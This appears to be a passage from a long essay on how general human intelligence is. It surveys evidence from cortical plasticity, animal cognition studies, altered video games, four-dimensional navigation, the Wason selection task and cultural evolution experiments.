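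Makin and Krakauer also point to children who were born with dense cataracts and had them removed as late as age twelve. The children could see some things immediately, and they experienced an illusion in which equal lines look unequal against a drawing of railway tracks. They could hardly have done so if other senses had completely taken over their visual cortex, although some may have seen a little before surgery.

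The dispute isn't over. Marina Bedny has proposed that areas of human cortex can take on a broad range of unrelated functions at birth, and reviewers of *Semantic representations in the visual cortex of blind and sighted humans* doubted that its findings counted against her proposal. But Makin and Krakauer make a good case that most known examples involve regions strengthening abilities they already had. This weakens the idea that any piece of cortex can learn anything, and it makes LeCun's prediction more plausible, since scrambled signals would lack the structure that visual areas are built to use. It gives little support to massive modularity, though, because a region that can locate things by either sight or sound is less specialised than its usual name, "auditory cortex", suggests.

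### General ability from special parts

A person can lose the use of a specialised system and still have very general abilities. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old, but he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics. LeCun's imaginary child might likewise see badly and still learn geometry.

The brain can also make new specialised parts. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently few people could read, so evolution can't have produced a module for reading. Yet literate people have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, and damage to it can leave them unable to read although they can still speak and write. Makin and Krakauer report that when sighted people learned Braille, this patch became active as they read with their fingers. A specialised region in an adult brain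 may therefore be the result of a general ability to learn, and its existence doesn't show that it evolved for its present task.

Even the multiple-demand network is specialised in one sense. It seems to help with almost any subject, but it does this by organising the task, and it relies on other regions to recognise words or faces. A general-purpose mind can consist of specialised parts like these if they work together well and can learn to do new things.

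## How humans compare with other animals

The brains of other mammals also combine specialised parts with some ability to learn new things. Human generality might be the far end of a range that includes mice and monkeys, or it might be unique. To investigate, researchers can give many members of one species a set of different tests and see whether the scores correlate, as psychologists do with people. They can also compare many species and see whether those that do well on one kind of test also do well on others. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) calls a common factor within a species *g* and a common factor across species *G*.

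### Common factors within a species

The best evidence for *g* in animals comes from mice. In a typical set of tests, mice learn a route through a maze, tell odours apart and learn which signals to fear. Burkart and colleagues report that one factor generally accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in scores. Mice with high scores also tend to be better at ignoring distractions and at using elimination to work out what a new object means.

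*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) found only weak support for general intelligence in animals, even though those percentages sound close to the human ones. It collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests, which averaged 0.185.

The two findings are compatible. If every pair of *k* tests correlates at *r*, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. With five tests, that is 20 per cent even if the scores are unrelated, and 35 per cent if every correlation is 0.185. Chance can raise the figure further when there are few animals. In *Wild psychometrics*, 20 wild New Zealand robins took six tests. Most of the correlations were too weak to rule out chance, yet the first component accounted for 34 per cent of the variation. Randomisation tests supported the result, but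 20 birds is a very small sample by the standards of human research.

The low average could also be partly due to poor tests. An animal's score often changes a lot when researchers test it again. Troisi (2021) cites a meta-analysis that put the repeatability of animals' cognitive scores at between 0.15 and 0.28, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent. If two tests each had a repeatability of 0.25, their scores would have a correlation of only 0.25 even if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated. An observed correlation of 0.185 could therefore mean either that the abilities are only loosely related or that they are closely related but were measured poorly.

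Scores can also correlate for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Female marmosets and tamarins have outperformed males at solving problems, but females are keener on food and males spend more time watching for danger. Burkart and colleagues report that the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for how much attention the monkeys paid to the test. The number of options also matters, because monkeys that can get a reward half the time by guessing between two boxes may not bother to remember which one has the food.

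*General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so it can't explain how an animal's mind works or evolved. As with *g* in people, the strength of the general factor doesn't show how many things an animal can learn.

### Comparing species

Comparisons between species are more relevant to breadth. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined the results of nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, including tests of tool use and of reaching food by a detour. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single scale of ability correctly predicted 85 per cent of the species rankings. Great apes ranked highest, and species with larger brains generally did better.

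In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, using tools, learning from one another, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, and it correlated with Deaner's scale. The agreement is impressive because Deaner's study used laboratory tests, while these reports mostly described natural behaviour.

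Neither study included humans, and a few unusual species may account for much of the pattern in the second. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that 96 per cent of the recorded cases of primate tool use come from chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys. These animals remain far above average after researchers correct for how much each species has been studied.

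The result is also less clear among similar species. *A Modular Mind* describes a study in which the differences between macaques and baboons varied by type of task, with neither having a general advantage. Burkart and colleagues reply that the general abilities of such species may be too similar for the difference to outweigh their specialisms. This is plausible, and would also explain why comparing lemurs with apes, which differ far more, produces such a strong factor.

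People choose all these tasks, and usually choose ones they can do themselves. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* notes that there is little evidence linking primates' scores on standard tests of physical understanding to how well they find food. Tests based on what bats do well might rank the species very differently. The studies therefore show only that primates differ in ability on the kinds of task that interest people.

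### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from African and Indonesian sanctuaries with 105 German children aged two and a half. Every participant attempted the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total, spread over several days.

Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. Six were social and involved copying a solution, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by about as much on both kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

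| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward as its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Comparing quantities after adding to them | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
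| Using someone's cues to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have a specialised talent for learning from and communicating with other people, which they use to acquire most other human skills. The researchers doubt that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop many distinctively human abilities.

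The children and chimpanzees tied on physical tasks largely because of the stick task, which each participant attempted only once. Without it, the children would average about 73 per cent and the chimpanzees 67. Experience may also have affected the stick task results, since Burkart and colleagues note that chimpanzees from tool-using communities see a stick as a possible tool when genetically similar chimpanzees from elsewhere don't. The social result depends less on a single task. Without the copying task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees would fall from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still large.

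The children also did better on the three causal tasks that didn't involve using a tool. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

Critics could also object that the testing conditions favored the children. The experimenters were human, so only the children were watching their own species. A parent sat with each child, and some of the apes faced the experimenter through a mesh instead of the children's clear plastic window. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the animals dealt with a human or a member of their own species. They also found that the apes were bolder than the children with new objects and people, and that boldness didn't predict social scores.

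This is a good answer to the suggestion that the apes were frightened, but a weaker one to the suggestion that the children had more practice, because the children had spent two years with adults who pointed at things and showed them what to do. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred them to live with humans. That supports the idea that social skill can evolve separately, but it also suggests that the social tasks favour animals suited to human company.

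Another problem is that the tests measured skill. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children had matched them on physical tasks in about a quarter of the time. This might mean that children learn faster, or only that they mature differently. Herrmann and colleagues deliberately chose children too young for school, so the study is much more informative about where human development starts than about how far it can go.

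A special talent for social learning would not make humans narrow specialists, because someone who can learn from other people can learn anything those people know, whether sailing, cookery or algebra. Burkart and colleagues argue that social learning mostly uses general mechanisms anyway, since an animal that copies a skill still has to practise it. A specialised interest in what other people are doing could therefore have helped make humans so general.

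### Where animals match or beat people

The most famous animal to outdo people at a mental task is a chimpanzee called Ayumu. In a 2007 study, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed him five numerals scattered over a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares, which he had to touch in numerical order. When the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, too briefly for him to look around the screen, Ayumu got about 80 per cent of the sequences right, compared with about 40 per cent for university students.

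But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level, so Ayumu's results don't show that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. Still, Ayumu learned a task with written symbols, which no chimpanzee evolved to use, and did it as well as a trained person.

Clark's nutcrackers, birds in the crow family, bury tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn in thousands of places and find many of them months later. Few people could do that without a map. In laboratory tests in the 1990s, nutcrackers remembered locations better than related birds that depend less on buried food, but were no better at remembering colours. Their memory for locations appears to be a specialised ability that helps them very little with other tasks.

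Bats' echolocation depends on special senses as well as special processing. A bat that calls at 60 kilohertz produces sound waves about 6 millimetres long, short enough to bounce off an insect. Human tongue clicks, at around 3 kilohertz, have waves about 11 centimetres long, so most of the sound passes around anything as small as a moth. Learning would not remove that limit, but people can learn a coarser kind of echolocation. In 2021 Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues reported training 12 blind and 14 sighted people for ten weeks to judge the size and position of objects from the echoes of their own clicks. All improved, and some did as well as experts on some of the tests.

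Researchers can compare learning fairly only if each animal can sense what it needs to, and reversal learning tests help ensure this. An animal first learns, for example, that food is under a black cup and not a white one. Once it chooses correctly nearly every time, the experimenter swaps the cups' contents and counts how many attempts the animal takes to adjust. Poor eyesight might slow the first stage, but every animal that reaches the second can tell the cups apart. Burkart and colleagues report that reversal learning had the strongest association with *G* of all the tests in Deaner's study, so the species differences in that study are unlikely to be only differences in eyesight or hearing.

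Animals occasionally beat people at learning too. In the Monty Hall problem, a player chooses one of three doors, the host opens one of the other two that has no prize behind it, and the player may then switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In 2010 Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder gave pigeons a version with three lit keys, and after a month the birds switched almost every time. Students who played 200 rounds switched only about two-thirds of the time. The pigeons learned more from trial and error than the students did, although the students could have learned the best strategy in a minute if someone had explained it.

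### Do human abilities contain those of other animals?

If we count only what people can do with their own bodies and senses, human abilities overlap with those of other animals but don't include all of them. Nobody can catch moths by echolocation, as bats do, and probably nobody could match a nutcracker bird at recovering hidden seeds.

If we instead count what people could learn from signals they can sense, human abilities overlap much more with those of other animals. People matched Ayumu after practice, learned some echolocation, and can understand the Monty Hall problem. Other animals may still be able to learn some things that people can't, since researchers have tested people on only a tiny part of what animals learn. But people can learn at least a rough version of many animal skills, while no other animal has learned to do algebra or write a novel, even with human teachers.

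Seed (2010) concludes that other primates have the most basic mental skills that people use to deal with objects and with one another, so humans need not have a completely different kind of mind. The differences may lie in more complex reasoning, such as about relations, causes, time and other minds. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured generality on several different tests and found that humans tended to be more general than other animals, though other species had some generality too. The gap between an adult human and a chimpanzee is still enormous, partly because people have built up knowledge over generations.

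Humans can be the most general animals without having every ability that other animals have. Similarly, someone who speaks thirty languages but no Basque has a wider range than someone who speaks only Basque, even though each can say things the other can't.

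## How people do on tasks unlike those they evolved for

Someone who masters a new game in two minutes may be good at learning in general, or the game may resemble things they already know. To find out which, researchers can keep a task's formal structure, such as its goal and the steps that lead to it, while changing things people normally take for granted. If people then do much worse, the loss measures how much they relied on those assumptions, or priors. Every learner needs some priors, so the interesting questions are how large the loss is and whether practice makes up for it.

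### A video game without the clues

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and fetches a key to open a door. They made altered versions, all with the same shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version once. The researchers told them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them what the goal was.

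| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Screen turned on its side, so things fall sideways | about 3 | more than 3.3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
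| Dangers drawn as treats, and useful things as dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space filled, and platforms and ladders all drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Decoys that hid where the objects were hurt players' performance even more. When all the visual clues were removed, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the average of 20 minutes probably understates how hard this version was.

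Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program that explores out of curiosity. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one, in which a robot has to reach a princess. People finished this game in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after the researchers redrew it. The program needed about 4 million actions for either version. Redrawing the game roughly halved people's advantage, but the program still needed about 600 times as many actions as they did. In the redrawn game, people could still expect things to fall and the left arrow key to move them left.

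In further versions of the small game, the program did no worse without recognisable objects or obvious ladders. But it took nearly twice as many actions when platforms and ladders that worked alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen. This design gave even this program a prior, which no longer held in that version of the game.

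Later programs learned much faster. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues reported that their program EfficientZero had a higher median score than human testers after about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. They used the ordinary versions of the games, so the result doesn't show how much redrawing them would slow a newer program. A program that had first learned from pictures and text made by people might well be slowed as a person is, since it would also have learned that keys open doors.

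Some of the priors that the players lost came from experience rather than evolution, such as knowing what a key is for. But Dubey and colleagues point out that the most useful priors in their game are also among the earliest to appear in childhood. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise particular objects quickly and accurately until about 18 to 24 months. This is only one game, and some changes to it were more drastic than others, so the priors might rank differently elsewhere.

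Priors can also make people miss things. In another small game, the researchers hid rewards in what looked like empty space. All 30 players went straight to a princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' guess was sensible, since the goal of most games with a princess is to reach her, but it kept them from discovering the hidden rewards.

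### Short routes and long ones

A travelling salesman problem with 20 points on a map has about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, yet people often find one close to the shortest by eye. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* found that the time people take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points, at least from 10 points to 120.

Chollet argues that people's ability to find short tours is narrow. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says that people do far worse when they have to find the longest tour instead. *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006) reports two experiments that compared these tasks. Untrained adults reliably beat simple computer methods at finding short tours through up to 60 points. When they had to find long tours, they did worse than a program that always went to the furthest unvisited point.

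For a program that works from a table of distances, finding the longest tour is nearly the same task as finding the shortest. Suppose that no two of the 20 points are more than 100 kilometres apart, and replace each distance *d* in the table with 100 − *d*. Every tour has 20 legs, so a tour of length *L* now has length 2,000 − *L*, and the longest tour has become the shortest. But people work from the picture, where a good short tour looks like a tidy outline and a long tour looks like a tangle. The shortest tour never crosses itself, because uncrossing two legs always makes a tour shorter. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, also attribute people's success mainly to perception. In their account, people see clusters of points, sketch a tour through the clusters and then fill in the details.

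Chronicle and colleagues think their result fits an inborn ability to find short routes. It also fits a lifetime of practice, since people take short cuts every day and almost never look for the longest route. The poor performance is also easy to correct, since anyone with a ruler who knew to always go to the furthest remaining point could match the program that beat the participants.

### Learning to move in four dimensions

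Chollet's claim that people can't handle four dimensions might still be right if calculating with them only requires following formulas. Several experiments have tested whether people can also learn to navigate a four-dimensional space.

In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) gave five adults a computer game to play at home, usually for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. The player travelled along a corridor with three right-angled bends and then had to point straight back to the hidden entrance. In the four-dimensional version, the corridor could turn left or right, up or down, or in two extra directions, "hot" and "cold", marked with red and blue. After each attempt, players saw how many degrees off they were.

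Pointing at random gives an average error of 90 degrees. A player could do much better by ignoring one of the four stretches of corridor and using ordinary three-dimensional skill on the rest. If the stretches were equally long, the true direction would be (1, 1, 1, 1) and this player would point along (0, 1, 1, 1). The cosine of the angle between these directions is 3/(√4 × √3), so the error would be 30 degrees. The stretches varied in length, and in a simulation this strategy gave an average error of 28 degrees when carried out perfectly.

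Four of the five people beat that figure. Their errors over their last ten attempts averaged 15.7, 15.6, 7.6 and 16.8 degrees, after about 1.5 to 5.5 hours in the four-dimensional mazes. By then, two of them were at least as accurate in four dimensions as in three. The fifth person averaged 28.1 degrees and stopped after 164 attempts.

*Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews this and similar studies. In one, four adults judged distances and angles in four-dimensional shapes without feedback, and the true values accounted for 29 to 81 per cent of the variation in their answers. In another, 12 people explored a four-dimensional cube for up to three hours, and eight of them then navigated around it successfully. These are very small groups, mostly of college students.

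Ogmen and colleagues also report the objection that players in the maze study could have solved the mazes with algebra, without forming any mental picture of the space. This matters for understanding how the brain represents space, but less for judging how much people can learn, because a player who uses algebra to find the way has still learned to find it. The experiments are good evidence that people can handle four dimensions, although they don't show that anyone can picture a four-dimensional cube as readily as an ordinary one.

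### How much people can hold in mind

Working memory is the information that someone can keep in mind while using it. Most adults can repeat a list of about seven random digits. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the underlying limit is only about four chunks, where a chunk is anything the person treats as a single item. The ten letters FBICIANASA are hard to remember one by one, but someone who spots the FBI, the CIA and NASA has only three chunks to remember.

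This explains why multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally is so hard. The usual method takes 100 small multiplications, and without paper a person must memorize the 20 digits of the question before starting. But some people learn to do similar calculations. Competitors at the Mental Calculation World Cup multiply eight-digit numbers and write down only the answer. Guinness World Records credits Shakuntala Devi with multiplying two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds in 1980.

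The same year, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating digits for more than 230 hours and increased the number he could repeat from 7 to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six. He had learned to fit more digits into each chunk, but his working memory had apparently not grown.

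Chunking helps less when someone has to consider several things in relation to one another. For example, the effect of a fertiliser may depend on the soil, and the difference the soil makes may depend on the rainfall. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of such relationships. Participants were slower and less accurate with four interacting factors than with three, and did no better than chance with five. This looks more like a real limit on unaided thought than the difficulty with long multiplication, although the study didn't test whether months of practice would raise the limit.

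### Four cards

Reasoning can also depend heavily on what a problem is about. In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the cards show A, G, 7 and 8, and you have to say which ones you must turn over to find out whether the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other" is true. The answer is A and 8, because only a card with an A and no 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 7, or just A. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) puts the usual success rate at around 10 per cent.

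Most people succeed when they have to enforce a social rule instead. In one version they play a police officer checking that anyone who drinks beer is over 19. The cards show a beer, a Coke, an age of 16 and an age of 22, and most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. People also did well with unfamiliar rules about what someone may or must do, but often failed with familiar rules that only described facts. This is evidence against psychologists' first explanation, that people reason better about familiar, concrete things.

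Cosmides explained this with an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting the condition for it. In her best-known experiment, published in 1989, men in an imaginary tribe could eat cassava root only if they had a tattoo. About three-quarters of people chose the right cards. She also tested the reversed rule, that a man with a tattoo eats cassava root. Most people still looked for untattooed men eating cassava, although logic now required them to check different cards. This is good evidence that they were looking for cheats, and that social rules had not simply improved their logic.

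Sperber and colleagues proposed a more general explanation. People ordinarily take "if P, then Q" to suggest that there are cases of P with Q, so they check the P and Q cards. They choose correctly when the context makes them hear the rule as denying that P ever occurs without Q. A rule against underage drinking has this effect, but so should many statements that have nothing to do with cheating.

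They tested this with a story about a prince who boasts of his country's free-market economy. When he said that everyone of working age had a job, in effect denying that there was unemployment, 70 per cent of students chose the right cards. When he said instead that people over 65 had no jobs, which nobody had doubted, 25 per cent chose correctly. In two other experiments, the success rates were 78 per cent against 26, and 65 per cent against 16.

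The last experiment avoids a possible objection to the one about the prince, that the students were trying to catch him in a lie, which is close to catching a cheat. In the new story, a machine should print an E on the back of every card with a 6 on the front, but it has been printing an A on some of them. A man repairs it and announces that any card showing a 6 will have an E on its other side. Of the 21 students who read this story, 57 per cent correctly chose the 6 and the A. The figure was 5 per cent when the rule was the same but there was no fault to look for and no hint that the only alternative to an E was an A.

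So people don't need a cheat detector to solve the selection task. They might still have one, and Sperber and colleagues accept that special abilities may play a part in the social versions. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, found that changing the context could lead people to choose either the right cards or the usual wrong ones, whether they were testing a rule as a description or as a duty. When Cosmides and her colleagues defended their use of the task, Sperber and Girotto (2003) replied in *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* that it was unsuitable for testing the cheater-detection hypothesis, and that nobody had yet tested the hypothesis properly because the research had relied almost entirely on this task.

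The usual wrong answer is also less foolish than it seems. Suppose the A card and the 8 card each independently have a probability *p* of breaking the rule. Someone who turns over only the A will misjudge the rule only if the A obeys it and the 8 breaks it. The probability of that is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 per cent. In ordinary life the risk is usually smaller. To find out whether all ravens are black, looking at ravens works much better than searching through everything that isn't black. *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task* (Oaksford and Chater, 1995) argues that people choose the cards they expect to be most informative, applying a good everyday method to a puzzle it doesn't suit.

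### Slow learning and inability

These experiments are strong evidence that human learning and reasoning are specialised, in the sense that people are fast when a task matches what they expect of objects, space or conversation, and can lose much of that speed when it doesn't. The experiments are much weaker evidence about which tasks people could eventually learn, because most participants met the altered task only once, and players in Dubey's study could not play a second game.

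With practice, people can overcome even very old expectations. Ogmen and colleagues describe experiments in which people wore glasses that turned the scene upside down. They struggled at first, but some could eventually ride a bicycle through city streets, although the scene generally never came to look upright. Sperry's frogs, by contrast, never adapted to their inverted eyes.

Practice doesn't remove every difficulty. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits could repeat only six letters. Dubey and colleagues also made a version of their game with reversed gravity, scrambled keys and no visual clues. They had played an earlier version hundreds of times but still found this one extremely hard to finish.

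It can be hard to tell whether someone is learning slowly or has reached a limit. The fifth player in the four-dimensional mazes may have been unable to learn the task, or may have needed another week. Another player improved quickly over the first 20 attempts, then made no measurable progress for the next 120, with an average error of 46 degrees. About 50 attempts later, the error was down to 16 degrees. Anyone who had ended the experiment after 140 attempts would have concluded that this player couldn't learn to navigate in four dimensions.

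## What writing, tools and other people add

The people in those experiments worked alone, usually without notes or advice. The most famous examples of human generality, including science and the 747, which Hassabis cited, come from very different conditions. Tens of thousands of people worked on the 747, and they relied on centuries of other people's mathematics and metallurgy. In 2009 the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. He spent nine months on it and smelted some of his iron in a microwave oven, but the toaster lasted only about five seconds when he plugged it into the mains.

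"Human intelligence" can therefore mean what a person can do alone, what a person can do with books and tools, or what a society can do. Evidence that a society is general-purpose isn't necessarily evidence that each member is.

### Lost skills in Tasmania

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmanians lost skills after losing contact with their neighbours, which would mean that a society's abilities don't come only from its members' brains. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Bone tools became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and disappeared between 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears.

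Henrich assumes that Tasmanians were as clever as anyone else. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and a lucky few turn out better than the original. With *N* learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

Δ*z̄* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

A larger population produces more lucky copies, so its best member is likely to be more skilled. Suppose β is 1 and a skill is hard to copy, with an α of 8. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.87 per generation. With 800 learners, Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania, it falls by 0.74. An easier skill, with an α of 6, would keep improving even with 800 learners. The model therefore predicts that an isolated population will lose its most difficult skills while its simpler ones survive or improve.

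Another possible explanation is that people may have given up some tools because the climate made them no longer worth making. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place and kept their bone-tipped arrows, which took 14 steps and seven tools to make. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

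Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These could be made easily by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. If so, they lost a simple skill and kept more difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. The evidence that they once fished is also uncertain, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

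Vaesen and colleagues also point out that population size would have no effect in the model if children learned only from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that population size still has an effect if people occasionally copy the most skilled person. If they do this a tenth of the time and copy their parents otherwise, skill changes a tenth as fast but in the same direction. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

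Comparisons of other societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, and only two of them supported an effect. Henrich and colleagues reply that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census of one group doesn't measure. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself found an effect. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that among 40 societies of farmers and herders, the larger ones had more tools and more complex ones. The effect may well be real, though Tasmania is a weak example of it.

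### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can change the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues showed players how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a more complicated, more valuable fishing net. The players worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could see what others in their group had made. By the end, some groups were making only arrowheads.

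| Group size | Number of groups | Groups still making nets | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 47% | 36% |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 58% | 59% |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 83% | 83% |
| 16 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 97% |

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse relative to their size. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, objects that their calculation treated group members as independent of one another. He estimates that a player alone would have had a 20 per cent chance of still making nets. The last column of the table shows how often at least one member of a group would still make them at that rate, which is close to what happened. Being in a large group therefore probably didn't make each player much better or worse at keeping the skill, but a large group had more players who might keep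 it.

Having more people to learn from can also be confusing. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 people make paper planes. Some worked in chains of eight generations, each person studying planes from the one before. When people saw one earlier plane, flights lengthened by 1.21 metres over the chain. When they saw two, the gain was 0.22 metres, and when they saw four, flights became 0.23 metres shorter. Fay and colleagues suggest that several planes were too much to hold in working memory.

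But the participants had to look at every plane, good or bad. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues in which people learned tasks such as tying complex knots. Chains of learners did much better when each person could learn from five predecessors instead of one. With five, learners could concentrate on the most successful person. A larger group seems to help mainly when its members can tell whom to copy.

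Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested whether groups can make things that individuals can't. Players combined up to four items at a time to discover tools, which they could use to discover more tools and eventually carve a totem pole. The six starting items allow 209 combinations, and after four discoveries there are 1,000. Even a plain log required at least eight discoveries. In 45 minutes, 18 per cent of people working alone built a totem pole, compared with 70 per cent of people in groups of three and 87 per cent in groups of six. When members of a group of six could see one another's tools but not how to make them, 65 per cent built one.

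A group of six can also work six times as many hours as one person. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) gave 570 people the same game and compared their results after equal total playing time. One person who played for 25 minutes on each of four days clearly outscored a chain of four people who each played for 25 minutes and passed on their recipes. In the last session, the returning player spent 3.2 minutes remaking earlier discoveries, while the fourth person in a chain spent 8.7 minutes. Group members also wasted effort by trying the same combinations as each other.

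So an hour of one experienced person's time can be worth more than an hour divided among beginners. But a society can spend four hundred years on metallurgy, far longer than any person can. The experiments cover a small part of one afternoon's learning, so they can't show how much a society gains from lasting longer than its members.

### What school does to one person

Culture can also change what someone can do alone. In 1931 and 1932 the psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Soviet Central Asia, many of whom couldn't read. He told them that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Villagers without schooling often refused to answer. One said he had seen only a black bear and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen. People with even a little schooling usually solved problems like this.

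Luria thought that literacy and the new collective farms had changed how people reasoned. But the refusals don't show that the villagers couldn't draw the conclusion. A young man who was listening said that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears must be white. The villagers may have thought it foolish to vouch for a stranger's claim about a place they had never visited. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned from unfamiliar premises much better when the premises were about a distant planet. It seems they could already reason this way, and needed only a sign that they should accept the premises for the sake of argument.

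Most of the literate people Luria tested had also been to school, so he couldn't say whether literacy or schooling had made the difference. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the two in Liberia in the 1970s. Many Vai men there could write letters and keep records in the Vai script, which they had learned from friends or relatives without going to school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole report that these men did little better than illiterate people on tests of logic and classification. Schooling improved performance on several of the tests, especially when people had to explain their answers. Vai literacy helped with tasks that resembled reading the script, such as working out a sentence from a string of pictures. Learning to read and write doesn't by itself seem to make someone a better reasoner in general, though it gives them access to what other people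 have worked out.

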